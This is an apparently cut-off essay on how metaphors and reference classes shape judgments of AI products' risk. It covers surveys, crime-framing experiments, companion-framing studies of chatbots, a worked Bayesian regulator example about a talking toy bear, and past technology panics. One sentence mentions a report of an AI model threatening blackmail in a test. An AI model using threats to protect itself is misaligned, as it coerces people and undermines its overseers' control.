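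Designers choose these cues, and a company can choose different ones for different audiences. For example, a company might advertise a friend who is always there, then later tell a court that its product is entertainment software and that no reasonable user would take the characters for real. The customer would start by comparing the product to a friend, and the judge by comparing it to entertainment. This need not be dishonest, because both descriptions can be true. It becomes a problem if the company profits from a feature under one description and denies it under the other, for example by selling the character's affection and then arguing that nobody could have relied on it.

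Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* (2025) quotes Michiel Smit on two arguments that lawyers can use about AI and copyright. If an AI system is a brain, it learns from books much as schoolchildren do, and copyright holders cannot object to its training. If it is a mere tool, like a paintbrush or a camera, what people make with it deserves copyright protection. A developer would like to win both arguments, but they conflict because the first requires a system that learns as a person does and the second requires one with no expressive potential of its own. Companies have a similar interest in the words that legislators use to define their products.

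### What the public compares AI to

People also bring their own comparisons. Between May 2023 and August 2024, *From tools to thieves* surveyed American respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___" in their own words. The researchers grouped the 11,790 usable answers by meaning into 20 dominant metaphors, first with software and then by hand.

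No single comparison came close to a majority. Tools such as calculators and Swiss Army knives accounted for 10 per cent of answers, and so did brains. Search engines followed with 9 per cent, then assistants and robots with 8 per cent each. Only 4 per cent of answers compared AI to a child, 2 per cent to a friend and 0.5 per cent, or 57 people, to a thief. The question was about AI in general, so these figures don't show what people would compare a companion app or a talking bear to, though "friend" would presumably be more common for the app.

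Over the period, comparisons to a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, and comparisons to a computer or a search engine became less so. The researchers scored an answer as human-like if a language model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it" in the sentence, and the share of such answers rose by 34 per cent. Warmth, which they measured by how close an answer's wording came to lists of warm and cold words, rose by 41 per cent, while competence fell by 8 per cent. The warmth measure is rough. "It grinds my gears" was scored as warm, and a remark that AI is like a "forever friend" because it can't get up and leave was scored as cold.

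People's metaphors for AI were modestly related to their attitudes towards it. How often people used AI, their age, gender and ethnicity, and the survey date together accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust and 10 per cent of the variation in willingness to adopt AI. Adding the metaphors and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised these figures to 21 and 18 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it much less. The researchers say their data cannot show whether the metaphor or the attitude came first. Someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. Participants also gave their metaphor before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers.

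Scholars' metaphors for AI seem to have moved in the opposite direction from the public's. Making Science Public compared metaphors from August 2024, many of them oracles, wizards and digital assistants, with metaphors from the academic literature of 2025, which more often describes AI as a funhouse mirror, a Ouija board or snake oil. The comparison is informal, and its author compiled both lists with help from the chatbot Claude. Much of the change may come from who was speaking, since technology companies and enthusiasts supplied many of the early metaphors and critical scholars supplied most of the later ones. Some months later, the author added that the mood might be returning to optimism, but of a better-informed kind.

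## What happens to judgments when only the comparison changes

People who compare AI to a thief trust it less than people who compare it to a brain, but a survey cannot show whether the comparison caused the distrust. Researchers can test this by giving randomly assigned groups descriptions that differ only in the comparison. If the groups' judgments then differ by more than chance would explain, the comparison caused the difference. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and psychologists disagree about what they show. Newer experiments on AI suggest that a comparison can change what people believe a language model is while hardly changing how they use it.

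### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, began by asking 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a wild beast preying on one. Everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading, while those who imagined the beast all wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it. The researchers predicted that people would carry these remedies over to crime.

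Researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of those who read about the beast proposed mainly enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about the virus. The others favoured social reform, such as better schools.

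The students also underlined the part of the report they thought had influenced them most. Only 15 (3 per cent) underlined the metaphor, and most chose the statistics. The others may still have noticed the metaphor, since people can notice a word without thinking of it as a reason. In a 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the same researchers found that the metaphor influenced even people who could not remember it.

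Four further experiments, run online, varied how participants encountered the two words. In the last two, participants chose an issue to investigate instead of proposing a remedy. For those experiments, the table counts a choice of police or prisons as enforcement.

| Experiment | Where "beast" or "virus" appeared | Enforcement, "beast" group | Enforcement, "virus" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | In phrases throughout the report | 74% | 56% |
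| Second | One word in the opening sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Third | In a vocabulary task before a report with no metaphor | 64% | 65% |
| Fourth | One word in the opening sentence | 40% | 22% |
| Fifth | One word in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

In the third experiment, merely thinking about beasts had no effect. Participants had to read that crime *was* a beast, and read it early in the report. *Metaphors We Think With* suggests that an early metaphor gives readers a framework for interpreting what follows. For example, participants read that the city's "defense systems" had weakened, which could mean its police or something more like its immune system. A metaphor in the last sentence comes too late to affect that interpretation, because readers have already settled on a meaning.

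### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, objected that the original researchers had not compared the two metaphors with a non-metaphorical description or recorded what readers thought beforehand. They also suspected that supporting phrases, such as the one about weakened defences, had contributed to the original result. They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem", and removed the supporting phrases for half of the readers. Readers ranked five policies: street patrols, longer prison sentences, education, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch programmes. The researchers ran the experiment once in the Netherlands, with 253 people, and three times in the United States, with 259, 252 and 1,026 people.

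The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the four experiments. Readers were scored from 0 to 2 by how many of their top two policy choices involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 when crime was called a beast, 1.09 when it was called a virus and 1.10 when it was called a problem. Reading about crime at all seemed to matter much more. Where researchers also asked for opinions beforehand, the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever word people read. Part of this rise may come from a change in the question, which was about a country's main cities in general before the reading and about one city in trouble afterward.

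The first three experiments were too small to settle much, with less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect. The researchers calculated that the fourth was large enough.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the problem was how Steen and colleagues had classified neighbourhood watch programmes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. In the original research, 35 raters had given the programmes an average of 59 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), but 242 new raters in 2014 gave them 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggested that public attitudes had shifted, perhaps partly because of news about race and policing. They reclassified the programmes as reform and combined part of the largest replication with a new experiment, for a total of 876 readers. Of those who read about the beast, 34.0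 per cent now put an enforcement policy first, compared with 29.6 per cent of those who read about the virus. Under the old classification, the effect had run the other way.

The new ratings justify the change, but the result is fragile if it reverses when one of the five answer options moves to another category. The gap was statistically significant (p = 0.041) in a model that also took account of readers' age, sex and politics. A plain comparison of the two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a gap this large would appear about one time in six even if the metaphor had no effect. There is stronger evidence that the metaphor affected support for the neighbourhood watch option, which 32 per cent of the virus group put first, compared with 20 per cent of the beast group. The metaphor seems to have changed people's choices, but whether it made them tougher on crime depends on what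 they thought a neighbourhood watch was for.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a cleaner test in which 521 people chose between street patrols and education as a response to crime. Among those who read about crime as a beast, 61.0 per cent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 per cent of those who read about it as a virus (p = 0.039). In 2011 they had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In 2015 they put it at 5 to 7 percentage points, which is smaller than the gap of 10 to 20 points between Republicans and other people in choosing enforcement. They also found that about 65 per cent of readers could recall the metaphor or a close synonym, but that it influenced these readers no more than the rest.

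They also objected to using "problem" as a neutral word. Raters thought "Crime is a problem" made crime sound much less severe (58 out of 100) than the beast metaphor (80) or the virus metaphor (78), so the sentence does more than remove the metaphor. Experiments on AI face the same difficulty, because "software" brings expectations of its own, even if it may seem like a neutral alternative to "companion". An experiment can show that two comparisons lead to different judgments, but it is much harder to show how far either one moves people from what they would have thought without any comparison.

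### Metaphors in general

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that the effects are typically small. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, found an average correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and a change in attitude, which accounts for about half of one per cent of the variation in people's attitudes. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single new metaphor early on and the subject was already familiar.

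It is unclear what this implies for new AI products, which by definition are not very familiar. Steen and colleagues mention a contrary hypothesis that metaphors may influence people only when they need one to understand the subject. People can easily understand crime without a metaphor, but they may need one to understand a talking bear that sends a child's questions to a language model.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled 91 studies of political messages with 34,783 participants. A journalist who writes that two candidates are "neck and neck" is using metaphorical words, while one who reports an election mainly as a question of who is ahead is using a metaphorical concept, that of a race, even if the language is literal. Both kinds of message changed beliefs and attitudes more than non-metaphorical ones did, and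 concepts had the larger effect.

This suggests that the most influential comparisons may be unstated. Without mentioning drugs, a journalist could treat a chatbot as one by asking how long users can go without it and who profits when they come back. But the journalist would also choose different facts than if they were treating the chatbot as a toy, and readers may be responding to those facts rather than to the comparison.

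### Language models as machines, tools or companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested comparisons that people actually make about chatbots. In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The videos were less than five minutes long and had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and account of how the models learn from data. In the one section that differed, the machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video described the tasks they are good for, and the companion video presented them as potential social partners with intentions of their own.

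Participants then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings after the companion video were about half a point higher for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for a group the researchers called emotional, which included free will and self-awareness (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of bodily capacities barely differed. Even after the companion video, the average rating for emotional capacities was near the bottom of the scale, so most viewers had presumably not concluded that chatbots have feelings, though they were less inclined to rule it out.

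The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities directly, so some viewers may have just repeated what they had heard. But the effect remained when the researchers left those five out. Viewers had inferred further capacities from the ones the video described, as people do when they reason by analogy.

People trusted the language models' outputs more after the tool video than after the companion video, with average ratings of 4.77 and 4.31. The other two groups fell in between, so it is unclear whether the tool video raised trust, the companion video lowered it, or both. People who had seen the tool or machine video were also more confident that they could get a language model to do what they wanted (5.39 and 5.15) than people who had seen no video (4.70). The tool video went with the most trust, although "tool" can seem the cautious word for a chatbot because it does not suggest a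 mind. That trust could be a problem if the chatbot is often wrong.

Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their ratings of mental capacities (4.95, against 4.47 for people who watched nothing), although the two groups' average ratings were almost the same.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a task. Participants had help from a fictitious language model called Theta in answering eight hard factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One self-contradictory answer was that diving at Port Royal was possible but that the authorities had banned it.

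The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but the videos made no detectable difference to how much people relied on Theta overall. Participants gave the same answer as Theta 77 per cent of the time after the companion video, 75 per cent after the machine video, 74 per cent after the tool video and 76 per cent after no video. The machine video made people warier of contradictions, however. Agreement with Theta fell from 85 per cent when its answer was consistent to 62 per cent when it was not across all groups, and from 87 to 57 per cent among those who saw the machine video. This caution was useful, but it did not necessarily improve their judgment, since half of the contradictory answers reached the right conclusion.

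Experience with Theta also weakened some effects of the videos. Among people who had seen the companion video, those who had not yet done the task rated the models' cognitive capacities at 5.83 on average, and those who had done it rated them at 5.41. Among people who had seen the tool video, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. A comparison may have the most influence before people have used a product, which is also when they decide whether to buy it.

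### Human-like wording

Critics of writing about AI often object more to ordinary verbs, such as "thinks" and "understands", than to explicit comparisons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording matters in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they asked Americans without a background in computer science for their views on AI before and after giving them seven or eight pages of articles to read. They excluded people who failed a reading test, which left 815 participants.

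Most participants read neutral articles, either about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. The researchers edited each article into two versions with the same content. Some readers of the language model article read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". A separate group of 97 people read unedited warnings about AI, including an article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's fears and a report of a model threatening blackmail in a test.

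The researchers measured 13 outcomes, including views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, and whether it is good for society. They reported the results as Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it makes a difference of roughly the size the researchers had in mind. By convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence and one above 10 is strong.

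When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The Bayes factors were between 6.4 and 7.3 for responsibility, 7.1 for loss of control, and 8.2 for effect on society. On a five-point scale, people who read about language models became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, and the rise was the same for both versions.

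This is moderate evidence against an effect of the size the researchers treated as small but meaningful, which was a shift of 12.5 percentage points on questions with two possible answers. The results are weaker evidence against a shift of 5 points, about what Thibodeau and Boroditsky found for crime in 2015. Hou and colleagues say that an effect could be too small to detect with 815 participants, and that small effects could still matter when a message reaches millions of people.

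The warnings, though frightening, changed only some views in a single sitting. Opinions of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on the five-point scale, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, with a Bayes factor of 37. The evidence favoured no change for three other outcomes and was inconclusive for eight.

One of the inconclusive results, on loss of control, may understate the effect of the warnings. The researchers used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition, and the later ones were more extreme. The first set included the claim that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the claim that humans may become unable to turn advanced systems off. Agreement fell in every group, but by only 0.14 points after the warnings, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points after the neutral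 articles. The more extreme statements may have hidden an increase in worry about control among people who read the warnings.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ partly in that some stated a category and others only changed the wording around it. Chen and colleagues' companion video had a whole section presenting language models as companions. Hou and colleagues' readers knew throughout that they were reading about a language model or a recommendation system, and only the verbs changed. A sentence such as "Crime is a beast" falls in between, because it states a category but in only one word. The finding that metaphorical concepts have more effect than metaphorical words fits this pattern.

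Another possible explanation is that the companion video gave viewers different information from the machine video, as well as a different comparison, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the information the same. Viewers may have been responding more to the video's examples and explanations than to the idea of a companion. Leaving out the five capacities the video mentioned only partly solves this problem. Hou and colleagues' warnings also suggest that a text's content matters more than how it is expressed.

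The experiments also measured different judgments. Someone who accepts that a chatbot is a companion can easily conclude that it has something like a mind. Deciding who should pay when the chatbot gives bad advice takes more steps of reasoning, and other opinions, such as those about companies or personal responsibility, can affect each step. Chen and colleagues' results fit this account, since beliefs about mental capacities changed but overall reliance on Theta did not. So do the crime experiments, because describing crime as a beast readily suggests caging it. If this account is right, comparing a chatbot to a cigarette should affect whether people want warning labels more than whether they want it to keep conversations confidential, because cigarettes already carry warnings. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

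All of these studies measured opinions within minutes of a single exposure, whereas people hear about AI for years. Small effects could add up with repetition, perhaps because a comparison influences what people look up. In the fourth crime experiment, people who read about crime as a beast were more likely to look into police and prisons, where they would presumably have found more reasons to favour enforcement. A parent who thinks of a chatbot as a drug may likewise search for stories of addiction and find them. But people also hear rival comparisons, which could cancel one another out, and Chen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether the effects would add up or cancel out. The public's metaphors for AI became warmer between 2023 and 2024, but people were also using the products more during that time, so the change can't be attributed to what they had read or heard.

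People in these experiments answered questions about crime policy, language models in general or AI's effect on society. They were not asked how likely a particular product was to harm its users, which is the largest gap for anyone interested in product risk. Hou and colleagues cite two studies that come closer. In 2024 Inie and colleagues tested whether human-like descriptions of AI systems affected trust, and in 2025 Dorsch and Deroy tested whether it mattered if a car's AI was labelled "trustworthy" or "reliable". Neither study found an overall effect, but both suggested that the effect could depend on the technology, the wording and the judgment being made.

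Trust is also a poor measure of perceived risk. A parent may trust a talking bear to get its facts right and still worry about who can hear the recordings. Beliefs about minds are a poor measure too, because someone who thinks a chatbot has intentions might expect it to be kind or manipulative. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the companion video attributed more of a mind to language models than those who saw the tool video, but trusted the models' outputs less. Neither result shows which group would have thought a companion app more dangerous.

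## How a comparison becomes a probability of harm

To estimate the risk from a particular product, someone has to choose a reference class and use its base rate of harm as a starting estimate. None of these experiments studied this step. A parent who thinks of a talking bear as a toy would start from the share of toys that have harmed children. But the bear belongs to many classes, and their rates of harm differ.

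### One case, many classes

Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn illustrated it in *The Logic of Chance* with John Smith, an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is considering a stay in Madeira. Venn supposed that living there harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption. Both figures could be true, and Smith belongs to both groups, so his doctor could use them to justify opposite advice.

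In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Smith's doctor should therefore look for records of English people with consumption who went to Madeira. If there are only six, the doctor has to return to a broader class, and Reichenbach's advice doesn't settle which one.

Narrowing a class can also leave it with only one member. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, looks for a class that would help predict how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68, while Kim's father lived to 70 and his grandfather to 82. Dictators seem a better class, and dictators of small nuclear powers better still. But once Manheim adds that the dictator must know how Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after renouncing his nuclear programme, Kim is the only member. The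 talking bear presents a similar choice between soft toys, which have a long safety record, and soft toys that converse through a language model, which have hardly any.

The problem may seem to affect only people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also affects the main alternatives:

- On the classical account, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes in which something happens, so it depends on how someone divides up the outcomes.
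- On the logical account, it measures how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, so it depends on which evidence someone includes.
- On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a certain kind of set-up to produce a result, and one event can belong to many kinds of set-up.
- On the subjectivist account, it is a degree of belief. Subjectivists who require only that a person's beliefs fit together avoid the problem, but they give the parent no reason to prefer 5 per cent to 60. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they have to say which frequencies.

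Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional on something. "5 per cent, given that the bear is a soft toy" and "60 per cent, given that it is a companion app" can then both be correct. Hájek concedes that people still have to work out which figure to act on. Devanesan, in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023), likewise argues that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't help until someone explains which objective facts should constrain the belief.

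According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual case. A bank, for example, can check whether about 30 per cent of the borrowers it gave a 30 per cent chance of default did default, but a regulator assessing its first talking bear has no record of similar predictions to check.

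### Why past cases work for bridges and budgets

Forecasts from past cases can be very useful when people agree on which cases are comparable. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a textbook on decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members estimated that they needed another one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked one of them, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox said that about 40 per cent had never finished, the rest had taken seven to ten years, and this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

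Kahneman calls the team's own estimate an *inside view*, because the members reasoned from their plan and their progress so far. Fox's answer was an *outside view*, a forecast from the record of similar cases. Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's forecast was surely a fluke, but he defends the method because it indicates roughly where the answer lies, provided that the forecaster has chosen the class of cases properly. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people often neglect such records because they tend to see each problem as unique.

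*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. On average, railways had cost 44.7 per cent more than planners forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. A planner with a £1 billion budget for a railway would therefore start from about £1.45 billion. The British government decided in 2004 to use the method when appraising large transport projects.

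Transport planners have many finished projects to count, few people would dispute that a new railway belongs with other railways, and accountants can measure a cost overrun in pounds. People estimating the risks of new AI products lack all of these advantages to some degree. Few of the products have been on sale for long, and companies keep changing them. People disagree about what the products resemble and what counts as harm. Even a tally of past alarms about new technology would need an agreed rule for which alarms to include.

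Transport planners also know which way their forecasts usually err. Flyvbjerg blames the overruns on optimism and on deliberate understatement by people who want their projects approved, so planners correct their estimates upwards. With an AI product, the developer may underestimate the risk and an alarmed parent may overestimate it, and nobody has a record showing which error is more common. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that choosing a class is harder for new technologies, and that the method may miss unprecedented extreme outcomes.

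### A worked example

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a talking bear is harmful, meaning that after a year its owners are measurably worse off than they would have been without it. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of past soft toys were harmful by this definition, as were 30 per cent of internet-connected devices for children and 60 per cent of companion apps.

A small study then finds that children who own the bear sleep badly. Researchers would expect this result for 80 per cent of harmful bears and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so it is four times likelier if the bear is harmful. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

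odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For soft toys, the odds before the study are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4 gives 0.21, and dividing 0.21 by 1.21 converts these odds to a probability of 17 per cent. The table shows the results for each class, both for this evidence and for evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the bear is harmful than if it is harmless.

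| Class | Base rate | After the small study | After the much stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft toys | 5% | 17% | 84% |
| Connected devices | 30% | 63% | 98% |
| Companion apps | 60% | 86% | 99% |

The choice of class matters most when the evidence is weak. The stronger evidence reduces the gap between soft toys and companion apps from 55 percentage points to about 15, while the small study widens it to about 68. Evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes, and their probabilities become similar only when they are all close to 0 or all close to 100 per cent. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 100 would take four independent findings as strong as the small study's, because three give 64 and four give 256. Studies that use the same children or the same questionnaire are not independent, so they would add less.

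The regulator also has to decide how high a probability justifies action. One simple rule is to act when:

probability of harm × preventable loss > cost of acting

The preventable loss is the damage that acting would avert if the bear is harmful. If this loss is five times the cost of acting, the regulator should act when the probability of harm is above 20 per cent. After the small study, a regulator who classes the bear with soft toys should wait, while one who classes it with connected devices or companion apps should act. After the stronger evidence, the regulator should act whichever class they started from.

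A weak study may change people's estimates without changing their decisions. Suppose the small study had instead found that the children slept normally, a result four times as likely if the bear is harmless as if it is harmful. The estimates would have fallen to about 1 per cent for soft toys, 10 per cent for connected devices and 27 per cent for companion apps. Whatever the study found, a regulator who started from soft toys would wait and one who started from companion apps would act. Only a regulator who started from connected devices would need to see the result before deciding.

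The threshold is also open to dispute. If the regulator's only option is a warning label that would prevent half of the damage, the preventable loss falls to 2.5 and the threshold rises to 40 per cent. The comparison may affect these numbers too, because someone who thinks of the bear as a toy will probably imagine a smaller loss than someone who thinks of it as a companion.

### Reference class tennis

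People can also choose a class because it gives the answer they already favour. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. The example is a dispute about whether AI systems will one day rapidly improve themselves. One participant compared this idea to beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said such beliefs had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared it to earlier jumps in the rate of growth, such as those from farming and industry, and estimated that the next phase of growth would double output every week or two. Yudkowsky thought the origin of life was a closer match, and concluded that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too cautious. Whatever happened, someone could claim afterwards that it fit their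 class.

Yudkowsky accepts outside views, which predict from similar past cases, for tasks such as homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past. Yudkowsky considers the method reliable when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from one another. By this standard, soft toys are a poor class for predicting the effects of a talking bear's conversation, because the other toys don't converse.

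Hanson replied that the issue was how well grounded each side's categories were, and that he had not been trying to end the discussion. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) quotes him as preferring categories that a substantial intellectual community has found useful on related problems. This is a reasonable way to rule out categories that people invent to win an argument. But soft toys, a well-established category for studying choking and fire, may be a poor one for studying emotional dependence.

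The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants people to stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Kokotajlo says people now also use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing an idea because it sounds strange. He roughly estimates that only 20 per cent of uses involve a reference class. The phrase has a good reputation because of research on reference classes, but that research does not show that the other methods work. Kokotajlo wants people to name their method instead, so that others can ask, for example, which reference class they chose and why.

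Muehlhauser had already suggested a milder change, from "the outside view" to "an outside view", as a reminder that there are others. Kokotajlo's proposal seems more useful for arguments about AI products, because someone who says that "on the outside view" fears about chatbots will fade may have counted earlier fears, or may just feel that they have heard similar fears before.

### Averaging classes or modelling the cause

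Muehlhauser's answer to reference class tennis is to use several classes, weight them by relevance, and then adjust for anything else known about the case. With equal weights, the three base rates for the bear average about 32 per cent, which is above the original 20 per cent threshold. The small study would raise this to 65 per cent. Updating each base rate separately and then averaging gives only 55 per cent, which is too low because it leaves the weights unchanged. A worrying result is also evidence that the bear belongs with products that often cause harm, so those classes should gain weight.

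But the average depends on how people divide the classes. If someone splits soft toys into four kinds, each with a base rate of 5 per cent, and gives all six classes equal weight, the average falls to 18 per cent and the regulator should wait. John Stuart Mill's method of counting likenesses had the same weakness. Forecasters have more structured ways to combine analogies, but somebody still has to judge which classes are relevant and which are near-duplicates.

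The type of average can matter even more. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) gives figures for the risk from superhuman AI, including some based on a comparison with intelligent species. The estimates from this comparison range from less than one in ten billion to 50 per cent. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99 per cent. Their weighted geometric mean, which is based on multiplying the estimates and gives very small ones far more influence, is 0.0141 per cent, about 425 times lower.

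Another approach is to model the cause of the harm directly. *The Outside View isn't magic* recommends this as the way out of reference class tennis, if the model has enough variables and data. Muehlhauser thinks an inside view works best when people understand the causes well and know of few cases with similar causes. His example is the speed of computer processors, which rose for decades and then stalled around 2004, largely because engineers could not reduce power use fast enough to control the heat. A researcher who later examined the industry's forecasts reported in the comments that the forecasters had identified the obstacles and their timing quite accurately. But they had trouble turning that knowledge into a good forecast. They warned only that progress might stall, and their speed targets remained far too optimistic.

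People understand the effects of talking bears much less than engineers understood processors. Yudkowsky would still reason about causes here, but would draw only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence is lopsided. Hanson objects that it is far too easy to invent new theories about unfamiliar things, and would rely on concepts that have already worked elsewhere. A commenter on Manheim's post predicts that combining causal understanding with reference classes will work better on difficult questions than only searching for better classes.

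For the bear, the regulator could model each harm separately, beginning with dangerous advice. Suppose, again with imaginary numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, that a child has 500 conversations with the bear each year, and that children follow one piece of dangerous advice in 50. Then, for every 1,000 children with a bear, a child would follow dangerous advice once a year on average. Testers could estimate the first number by talking to the bear, and the company's records could supply the second, so neither requires deciding whether the bear is a toy. The third is harder to find. Researchers might estimate it from how often children follow dangerous suggestions from friends, adults or television characters, but they would then have to decide which of these the bear most resembles.

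## What past technology controversies can show

A regulator with no statistics on talking toy bears may compare them with earlier technologies that alarmed people. Past cases seem to support two opposite conclusions. Fears about radio and comic books look foolish today, which suggests that fears about chatbots will pass too. But governments took decades to act on early warnings about asbestos and leaded petrol. Neither set of cases shows how often alarms about new technology prove right, because the people who compiled each set looked only for false alarms or only for neglected warnings.

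### Radio and comic books

In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the way many of them consumed these stories to the way an alcoholic drinks. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) reports that Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. The possible harm from radio thrillers became one of the most publicised issues in broadcasting, according to Dennis, in *Chills and thrills*.

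Preston found that children who listened to more radio dramas were more nervous, and ate and slept worse. The dramas may have upset the children, or children who were already anxious and sleepless may have listened more. The comparison with alcohol also suggested that the habit would be very hard to break. Hardly anyone worries about radio drama now, and Orben thinks many parents would be delighted if it replaced their children's phones.

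The campaign against comic books had larger consequences. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954), the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that crime comics corrupt children. A Senate subcommittee held televised hearings the same year, and publishers adopted the Comics Code, which the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* entry "Wertham, Fredric" calls "defensive self-censorship". Carol Tilley, a library scholar at the University of Illinois, wrote in Boing Boing (2013) that Wertham's idea of a crime comic included *Superman* and stories in which cartoon animals hit each other on the head.

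Market surveys of the time indicated that more than 90 per cent of American children read comics. Even if comics had no effect on delinquency, about nine in ten young offenders would have read them, so Wertham, a psychiatrist who treated such children, would have met comics readers constantly. To show an effect, he needed to compare his patients' reading with that of similar children who had stayed out of trouble.

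Wertham also altered his evidence. Tilley read his papers after the Library of Congress opened them to researchers in 2010, and the University of Illinois News Bureau describes what she found in *BAM! WAP! KA-POW!*. A 15-year-old called Carlisle told Wertham that he could learn about burglary from one comic. In Wertham's book, Carlisle's words appear to come from five boys, and the book omits his remark that films "help a lot" with learning about robbery. Wertham also blamed comics for the truancy of Dorothy, a 13-year-old he had never met, without mentioning that she belonged to a gang, had a reading disability and had run away from home. Tilley writes in her abstract, which Bleeding Cool reproduces, that Wertham "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

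Tilley's findings discredit Wertham's case against comics, but they do not prove that comics were harmless. Teachers, librarians, judges and parents had also objected to comics since the 1940s, and Tilley writes that Wertham was not solely responsible for what happened to the industry.

Orben quotes a comparison of Wertham's own, in which a good gardener who sees one plant failing sprays the whole field and does not look for the cause in that plant alone. In using it, Wertham assumed that comics were a pest, which he had to prove, and ignored whatever else the spray might kill.

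### How the cycle works

Orben argues that alarms about new technologies recur because parents, politicians and scientists each respond predictably to a new technology. She divides this cycle into four stages.

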